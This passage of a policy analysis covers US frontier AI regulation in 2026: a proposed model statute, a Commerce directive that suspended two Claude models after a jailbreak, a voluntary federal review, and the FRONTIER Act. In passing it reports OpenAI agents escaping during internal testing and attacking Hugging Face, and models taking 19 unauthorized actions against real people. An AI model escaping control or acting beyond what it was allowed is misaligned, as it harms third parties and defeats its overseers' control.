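A developer would have to publish a safety framework if it had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research over the previous 36 months. That averages $333 million a year, a third of the yearly threshold he proposed with Ramakrishnan. The framework would have to state when the company would stop training or deploying a model, which SB 53 does not expressly require. A developer would also have to publish a "model specification" if its products had at least 25 million monthly American users and minors might foreseeably use them. The specification would set out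 how a model should behave, which rules no customer can override, and what the company does to protect children. Developers of language models made primarily for children would have to publish one regardless of their size.

The FTC would enforce these duties. Ball defines critical safety incidents more broadly than California does, and includes unauthorized access to unreleased weights even if nobody is hurt. His statute doesn't require companies to report incidents to a particular agency by a fixed deadline, so each company would set out its own reporting commitments in its framework. The statute also doesn't protect whistleblowers, require audits, or expressly require companies to follow their frameworks, although the FTC could treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

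In return, states could not impose new obligations on how developers build, test or release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. They could still regulate the people and businesses that use AI. A state could restrict how therapists use chatbots, for example, but could not make the developer redesign the model for that state.

Read literally, the statute would suspend the mildest frontier rules, such as the disclosure requirements in SB 53, but permit the harshest, such as SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Such a ban is not about any of the four areas the statute lists. Illinois might keep its audit requirement but not its requirement to publish the results. It is also unclear whether SB 53, already signed when Ball published his proposal, would count as a "new" obligation. Congress could fix these drafting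 problems, but it would have to decide how much the states should give up.

| | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Three years without new state rules in the four areas | Permanent federal disclosure duties, with possible penalties |
| Smaller developers | The same pause, usually with no new duties | Very little |
| States | A nationwide disclosure rule, and their full powers back after three years | Their own disclosure rules during the pause |
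| The public | Safety plans from rich laboratories with no product, and published rules for popular chatbots | Probably the states' mandatory incident reports, for three years |

The pause would end automatically after three years while the federal duties would remain, which favors the states in one respect. But Congress could extend the pause, and companies would have strong reason to ask for that. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan chose the same three-year period for their June 2026 draft.

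Ball admits that preemption works best when people agree on the right rules, and that they do not agree about AI. He sees the pause as time to think. The states would have given up little when he published the proposal in 2025, because California had only just signed its law and New York's was awaiting the governor's decision. They would give up more now, and after the events of summer 2026, three years seems a long time to rely on reporting terms that each company writes for itself.

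OpenAI's 2026 framework offers the states a better trade in at least one way. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, under what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", Congress would write the contents of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law and then preempt the states. Illinois's audits could then become a national requirement. But if Congress also copied the states' narrow definition of an incident, no state could correct it.

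## The 2026 shutdown of two Claude models and the voluntary federal review

In March 2026, the White House advised Congress against creating any new federal body to write AI rules. Less than three months later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two most capable models, and the company took both offline for all customers worldwide. Ten days before the restriction, President Trump had signed an order making federal review of new models voluntary. Both models were available again by July 1. The government has since written rules for its reviews but kept them private.

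### Claude Mythos and the change in Washington

Anthropic released Claude Mythos in April 2026 to a select group of users instead of the public because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. With public access, criminals could have used it to find an unknown flaw in a bank's systems and break in before the bank repaired it. The limited release gave Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive use of the model, a head start on repairs.

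O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that officials grew more worried after Anthropic warned that hackers could turn this ability against critical computer networks. David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI, described the warning less kindly, saying that Amodei came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Unlike most earlier warnings about frontier models, which concerned dangers that might appear later, this one concerned banks and government networks that officials already had to protect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped lead the response.

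The government was already testing some models. The Congressional Research Service describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the Commerce Department access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not cover other frontier companies or require anyone to publish the results. In early 2026, the department announced further testing agreements between CAISI and frontier developers.

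### The order that Trump dropped and then signed

On May 21, Trump called off a ceremony to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Under the draft, companies could have submitted their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that.

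Sacks had phoned Trump that morning. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks raised a fear within the industry that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly opposed the draft too, while OpenAI supported it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Trump's supporters were divided. Days earlier, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had asked him to make testing mandatory.

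Frazier and Rozenshtein favored the order but accepted that a 90-day wait was a real drawback. They also doubted that CAISI had enough staff, citing Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had counted six model releases in a recent three-month period. At that rate, officials would have about six models to test at any time if each spent the full 90 days in review, or about two with a 30-day limit.

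Under the order that Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. The developer of a covered model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, that will get the model early. Because the tests cover only cyber abilities, a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

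The 30 days come before the model goes to trusted partners. The order sets no limit on the time between that release and the public one, so the public could wait considerably longer than a month.

The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The May draft contained the same clause, so the shorter window is the clearest known change. Even though the review is voluntary, lawyers at Skadden warned that companies that don't take part may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or early access to other developers' models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

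### The directive of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic turned off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026).

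Lutnick relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets his department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export regulations also let the department send an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license because its product might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick named that risk in the letter but gave no evidence for it.

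| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | Over 100 approved US companies and agencies |
| July 1 | The public, worldwide, with a stricter filter | The approved US organizations, with talks about adding others |

### Whether the danger was real

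The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic replied that this gave attackers nothing new. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. One of those models, Kimi K2.7, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, so the directive could hardly have kept this ability from the Chinese military. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but the government does not appear to have published anything that contradicts it.

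Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the government's account at a House hearing in July. He declined to confirm a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

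That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after the directive, and officials may have had classified reasons they could not disclose. But it is also puzzling that they restored Mythos 5 first, since it had fewer safeguards and so would have been more useful to a foreign spy. They did, however, restore it only for organizations on an approved list.

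### How Commerce lifted the controls

On June 26, Lutnick let the approved organizations use Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not say what that meant. He also reserved the right to change the license requirements. On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both models.

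By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, which burdens ordinary programmers. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce did not publish its conditions for lifting the controls, so other developers can't tell which of these steps mattered.

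### Doubts about the law

Export law applies only if letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A person in Canada who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. The department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

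Commerce's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. But the rules on releases to foreigners in the United States exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government has a stronger case when foreign employees handle the weights themselves.

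The directive was also far broader than the regulation behind it, which concerns military intelligence users from certain countries. Lutnick's letter covered foreigners of every nationality. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process for controlling emerging technologies (Members of Congress' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later testified that is-informed letters need no interagency review. That may be true, but the members had asked about a requirement in the 2018 act, the other law Lutnick cited.

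Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on the directive.

### Doubts about the motive

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labeled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Some observers therefore suspected that officials had singled the company out, according to *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026).

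The treatment of OpenAI suggests that officials' concern extended beyond Anthropic. In late June, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Anthropic, by contrast, was threatened with prosecution, but it had reportedly turned down a request first. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether it judged the two companies by the same standard.

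### A framework that few people have seen

Agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of August 1. The White House presented it to selected companies three days later but did not publish it. An official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the government would broadcast them to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*).

Most of what is known comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. Various officials share the review, and no single office is in charge. During the 30 days, the developer would have to limit its employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs.

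That limit addresses the use of unreleased models inside the company, a risk that state laws barely cover. It could also slow research, since developers use their newest models to write code and run experiments. Officials told companies to submit versions as close to launch as possible. This makes the tests more realistic, but it leaves companies less chance to run their own checks during the 30-day review, so the review delays the launch by more. A late review would also have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during internal testing.

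The framework excludes open-weight models, though officials told companies they were considering adding them (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). The exclusion spares developers of these models a month's wait, but some are unhappy with it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that companies working with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model. They fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. It is too early to know whether customers will, but officials could end the confusion over who may apply by publishing the rules.

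In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to make the framework public. They argued that secrecy favors the largest developers, which have seen the framework, while everyone else has to work without knowing what it contains (Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). This is a stronger argument about favoring big companies than any made against the state laws, because a startup can at least read what those laws require.

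Some secrecy is sensible, because if the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn what American officials look for. But the order classifies only the tests and the threshold. The White House could publish the deadlines, the names of the officials who decide, and a way to challenge a decision without revealing either.

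### Whether the administration regularly prevents releases

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The criteria are unspecified, but "regularly" goes beyond the public evidence, which consists of two cases, both from June. In one, Commerce restricted Anthropic's models after their release. In the other, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers and expected to offer it more widely within weeks. The paper mentions three enacted state laws, so it dates from after Illinois enacted its law on July 6. By then, Commerce had already lifted the controls on Anthropic, and developers have kept releasing frontier models since.

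Other delays may have gone unreported. A company that waits 30 days for a review does not have to announce it, and one that hopes for government contracts has little reason to complain. The small number of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that reviews have been quick.

Companies may also find it hard to refuse the voluntary review. Kessler warned at the July hearing that his bureau could restrict a model's distribution if its developer stayed out of the process, S&P Global reported. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, also thinks companies cannot really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). Sacks was therefore partly right in May about where voluntary review would lead. But Kessler's threat rests on export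 law, which the government could have used without Trump's order.

The reviews have also begun to affect other testers. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. It wanted to secure US systems first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Testing one after the other would either delay launches or give the British testers less time. Their work has been valuable. In July tests, the institute found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had together taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations.

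CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Officials at the center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The center's judgments will persuade fewer people if political officials can influence them, and the companies under review have no public standard to check them against.

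### What unpublished criteria cost

Fable 5 was offline for about 18 days. In the earlier example, a developer with $1 billion in revenue lost $25 million for each month it delayed a new model. At that rate, 18 days would cost it $15 million, three times its yearly cost of complying with a disclosure law. Anthropic is much larger, so its loss may have been much greater.

The shutdown also created work for Anthropic's customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to find every product or internal tool that sent requests to the models, including software that switches to the newest model automatically. It also suggested checking which foreign employees had access. A small firm that builds on someone else's model has no duties under any of the state frontier laws, but it could suddenly lose its product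 in a similar shutdown.

The US government was among the testers who spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Despite this cooperation, Anthropic received the directive three days after the release. This gives other developers reason to doubt the main attraction of a voluntary review, which is that they can settle the government's concerns before releasing a model.

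Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that critics also argued unpredictable restrictions could push businesses and foreign governments toward Chinese models that seem easier to get. That is plausible, especially for customers abroad, whom the directive named as the problem. But nobody seems to have measured how many switched, and one 18-day shutdown probably did not slow American AI development noticeably. The greater harm would come from developers holding back or weakening models because they cannot predict what officials will do.

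### Whether the government needs emergency powers

Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that a government with no settled process would improvise when a threat arrived, and would probably go too far. The directive came 17 days later. Trump had already signed his order, but the framework was still seven weeks from completion.

The episode is weak evidence that the country needs a power to shut down models, because the jailbreak that prompted it seems to have been minor. It is much better evidence that export controls are a poor way to do it. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital would have lost access. Export controls also could not have recalled copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

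Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts". ARI proposes that an emergency order lapse after 72 hours unless officials ask a court to extend it. Under that rule, the June 12 directive would have expired on June 15, or the government would have had to show a judge why a jailbreak that worked on much weaker models justified the directive.

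## The FRONTIER Act: audits, emergency orders and state law

In June, the Commerce Department shut down two Claude models using export rules that were not written for chatbots. Six weeks later, six members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would give the department an emergency power designed for AI models, with deadlines, written reasons and eventual court review. The bill would also make most of what California, New York and Illinois require into federal law, and it would put the largest developers under continuous inspection by licensed private organizations. The July version would have displaced the three state laws. A November revision would let states go further, but the Republican who led the original bill has not joined it.

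### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Its main bargain was a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development in exchange for mandatory federal audits of the largest developers. The 269-page draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

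Safety advocates liked the audits but disliked the freeze. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft was worse than nothing. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

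The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the parts that concerned the Commerce Department, and introduced them on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The new bill overrides much less state law than the earlier version and has stronger audit and reporting rules. In her office's announcement, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Rep. Lori Trahan promised "commonsense transparency and independent oversight" that would not slow innovation.

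The July bill also drops the whistleblower protections that lawyers at the firm DLA Piper noted in the June draft (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, in *US Federal*). The sponsors may have left them out because a different committee handles employment law. California's and Illinois's whistleblower rules would probably survive, since they fall outside the subjects that the July bill takes away from the states.

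### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer much as California does, using the threshold of 10^26 operations. It adds two higher tiers based on revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates. A large frontier developer has had both revenue of more than $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion. For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Each tier adds to the duties of the one below.

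The three firms in this table are invented, and each has trained a frontier model.

| Firm | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | Tier | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory with no product | $10 million | $3 billion | Frontier developer | Transparency report with each release; incident reports |
| Mid-sized developer | $1.8 billion | $4 billion | Large | The same, plus a safety framework, a yearly audit, registration and summaries of internal risks |
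| Market leader | $45 billion | $60 billion | Very large | All of these, plus continuous assessment by an IVO |

Placing the laboratory in the lowest tier is a design mistake. It spends $1 billion a year on frontier research, but its low revenue exempts it from the framework and the audit. It owes a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, so it might publish nothing for years. Ball's model statute, which has no revenue test, would cover it. Congress could fix this by deleting the $50 million revenue condition. The condition protects very few companies that need it, since hardly any struggling startup has spent $1 billion.

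The bill creates a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who can raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects companies from a regulator who wants to apply the law to more of them. But if developers learn to train dangerous models with 10^25 operations, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

### Frameworks, incident reports and daily fines

The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, as California's SB 53 does. Unlike SB 53, it also requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for the framework's contents within 180 days and review them every year. This could answer the complaint that SB 53 lets a company promise almost nothing. For example, the minimum requirements might make every framework state when the company will not release a model.

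It is uncertain whether the Under Secretary could go that far. The regulations must address nine subjects, such as risk thresholds, cybersecurity and outside testing, but the text describes them as information about how the developer handles each one. A company could argue that "minimum requirements" means a minimum amount of explanation rather than a minimum level of safety.

The yearly audit closely follows Illinois's and would start a year after enactment.

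The incident rules are a much bigger improvement on state law. The FRONTIER Act drops California's injury requirement and counts any loss of control of a frontier model, or any unauthorized access to its weights, as an incident. OpenAI would very likely have had to report the attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours of having good reason to believe its agents had escaped. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so the Under Secretary would need to say whether an agent that deletes the wrong file counts.

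Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the six sponsors, cited that attack in the July release as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", but most details of such an attack could remain confidential under her bill. Developers would report incidents confidentially to the Under Secretary, who would share the reports with state attorneys general who opt in and give Congress an anonymized summary once a year. It would be a real gain for federal officials to know about these incidents, but the public would still depend on companies and journalists to learn about them.

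Each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. Suppose the mid-sized developer, which earned $1 billion last year, ignores a promise in its framework for 30 days.

| | Maximum penalty | Share of last year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | $30 million | 3% |
| SB 53, if a court counts one violation | $1 million | 0.1% |

The larger figure could change a company's decision, since it exceeds the roughly $12 million that the developer in the earlier example saved by skipping promised tests. But even $30 million is only about 0.1% of the market leader's yearly revenue of perhaps $25 billion.

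Unlike SB 53's penalty, this one also applies to the lowest tier. A startup that had spent $200 million on its only frontier model and posted the transparency report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, or 15% of what it had spent on the model. A court would probably impose far less than this maximum. But Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, promised that the bill would leave startups alone, and a lower cap for small developers would make that promise more credible.

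### What an independent verification organization would do

An auditor under the bill would check whether a company keeps its promises, while an independent verification organization (IVO) would judge whether those promises are good enough. Only very large developers would have to hire an IVO.

To get a license, an applicant would give the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests, its methods and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. A developer would have to give its IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including those for models it uses only internally.

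The IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so the developer could not soften them first. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether the fixes were enough. If the IVO later learned that its approval no longer held, it would have a week to tell the government. It would have 72 hours to refer any danger it considered imminent to the Commerce Secretary.

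This fills the largest gap in Illinois's SB 315, but the FRONTIER Act does not clearly require a developer to do what its IVO recommends. The penalties apply to a company that fails to hire an IVO, blocks its access, misses a deadline or lies in a response, but not to one that responds truthfully and on time without changing anything. The Under Secretary must write rules on the "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fix this. Otherwise, a company could publish an unfavorable assessment and keep selling the model until the danger became imminent.

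The developer would choose its IVO, which gives the IVO the same incentive to be lenient as in Illinois. But the bill does more to counter that incentive. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of an IVO whose approved models turn out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. The government's auditors would also report every year on whether IVOs were really independent.

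An IVO could not be held liable for a catastrophe unless someone proved willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This standard is very generous, since it would protect even a careless inspector. The likely reason is that no small testing firm could buy insurance against a pandemic, and few would apply without protection. Developers would get no such immunity, so a victim could still sue the company that built the model.

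The direct cost would be modest for the companies that pay it. An IVO that cost the market leader $20 million a year, four times the whole compliance bill in the earlier example, would take up 0.1% of the $20 billion it spends annually on AI development. Delay is less of a worry than under a licensing system because a company would not need its IVO's approval before releasing a model.

### Whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk

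An IVO would have to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

This test is sensible in principle, because a rule that allowed no risk would ban every powerful model, and one that ignored benefits would treat a cancer-research tool the same as a toy. The numbers make it difficult to apply. Federal agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. Suppose a model brings $20 billion a year in benefits and might help someone start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The deaths alone would count as a loss of $130 trillion, so the model passes only if the yearly chance of that pandemic is below about 1 in 6,500.

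Suppose one expert puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000. The first estimate implies an expected loss of $130 billion a year, and the model fails badly. The second implies a loss of $1.3 billion, and the model passes easily. No existing test can show which expert is right, because nobody has a record of similar events from which to calculate a rate.

Nobody is well placed to make the whole estimate. The developer knows how people use its model, but it has a strong incentive to be optimistic about the benefits. Biologists and security researchers can judge whether the model would usefully help an attacker. Intelligence agencies would have to estimate how many people are trying to make such a weapon, and a private IVO might never see their estimate. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against harms, but they can look at trials in which thousands of patients took the drug.

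The definition also doesn't say what the model should be compared with. If customers could use last year's model instead, the new one's benefit is only the improvement, which may be a small part of $20 billion. The test also becomes more permissive as models become more valuable. A model worth $1 trillion a year would pass with an almost 0.8% chance each year of killing 10 million people. Most of those people would not have agreed to the risk, and many would have received little of the benefit.

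If an IVO cannot tell whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk, it could read the definition in two ways. The mitigation must "ensure" that benefits outweigh risk, which suggests that the model fails. But the benefits need only be "anticipated", which suggests that it could pass, and an IVO that failed every uncertain case would fail nearly every advanced model and soon have no clients. The license rules discourage leniency, since an IVO protects itself by listing weaknesses and recommending fixes. Most IVOs would probably avoid weighing benefits against risk and instead compare the company's tests and safeguards with the best in the industry, as courts were to do under SB 1047, and add recommendations.

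That would still be useful, but it differs from the test in the bill, and developers could not predict how strictly an IVO would apply it. The Under Secretary could reduce this uncertainty by requiring IVOs to publish a range of estimates and by setting a level of risk that no benefit can justify.

### How an emergency order would work

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover development, internal use and release, and would apply to frontier developers in every tier.

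The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days. The department would then have 30 days to decide, and would have to show the developer the information it relied on and prove that the evidence was adequate. A provisional order would last at most 45 days.

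To continue the restrictions, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with a written factual finding. The order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times, with a fresh finding each time. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

Under the bill, no court could review a provisional order before the final order, except on constitutional claims. Fable 5 was offline for about 18 days, so another shutdown of that length could happen without a court examining the reasons. ARI's proposed limit of 72 hours without a court's approval would protect companies much better. The federal district court in Washington could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a standard that usually favors the government.

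The word "imminent" also restrains the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Under a literal reading, a model that creates such a risk today meets the definition even if the disaster is years away. A court might read "imminent" closer to its ordinary meaning, but Congress could easily specify that the harm itself must be near.

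The process would still be a large improvement on the June directive. Officials would have to state what the company must do to get the order lifted, tell Congress within three days and publish any final order, with redactions. They would also have had trouble justifying the June directive, because the Act's definition covers help with cyber weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and Anthropic had found that weaker models, including one from China, could do the same thing.

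The bill would make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue at once over an order issued any other way. However, Lutnick named foreign military intelligence as the danger in his June letter, and a future Secretary could avoid the new limits by giving the same reason. The exclusivity clause would be stronger if it also covered export controls on access to models that Americans can use freely.

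Open-weight models remain a problem because people unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them after an order. The order would apply to modified copies and to later models trained largely on the original's outputs, but it would bind only the developer, related companies and people who knowingly act with them.

### Three versions of the preemption clause

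The June draft would have barred state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. It would have blocked laws including California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to Your AI Reference (2026), citing Roll Call. The phrase has no obvious limit, since a rule on bias testing or copyright can regulate development just as a rule on catastrophic risk can. The draft had no federal replacement for many such rules.

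The July bill would instead bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection, among others. According to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this change persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, to support the bill.

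| | June draft | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules it would block | Those specifically about developing AI models | Disclosure, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk | None that are stronger than the federal rules |
| How long | Three years | No end date | Does not apply |
| Likely effect on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Disputed | Mostly displaced | Stronger provisions remain |

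The July clause was narrower but permanent. As in Ball's statute, it is unclear whether a law already in force imposes "new" obligations. The sponsors clearly thought it does, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws the clause was "aimed at". A judge relying on the text might disagree.

Like Ball's statute, the clause might block a state's disclosure rules but permit a ban on unreasonably risky releases. Of the changes Newsom's office recommended in November, it would block independent testing and wider incident reporting but might allow minimum safety standards and an emergency shutdown power.

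A more urgent defect was that the bill would have preempted the state rules on the day it became law, while giving large developers a year to publish a federal framework and get an audit. The reporting system could have taken six months to set up, and the first IVO assessment might have been 18 months or more away. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI companies, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. That would impose no new costs on developers, who already comply with California's law.

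On November 19, Trahan released a revision that leaves stronger state laws in place, making the federal rules a minimum instead of a maximum. Illinois could keep its audits even if a later Congress weakened the federal ones, and California could add a shutdown power. Developers would lose the single national rulebook, the main benefit the July bill offered them. For now that loss is small, because the three state laws barely conflict with one another or with the bill. It would grow if states adopted very different safety standards.

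### The SAFE AI Act

On the same day, Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and what Jacobs calls "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Jacobs describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy likes that it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, which appeals to Republicans who distrust federal power.

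By early December the sponsors had turned the outline into a discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that, under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The government would also set safety standards that the models had to meet. The FRONTIER Act leaves testing and standard-setting mostly to private IVOs. Government testers would not depend on the developer for their next contract, and they could use classified information about who is trying to build weapons. But CAISI would have to hire many more specialists, and the recent political pressure on it would matter far more if its tests decided what companies could release.

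The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. Hugging Face, for example, would have had a much simpler claim against OpenAI. This would encourage companies to build better sandboxes without officials specifying how. It could also deter firms from releasing agents that act on their own, especially small firms, which one lawsuit could ruin.

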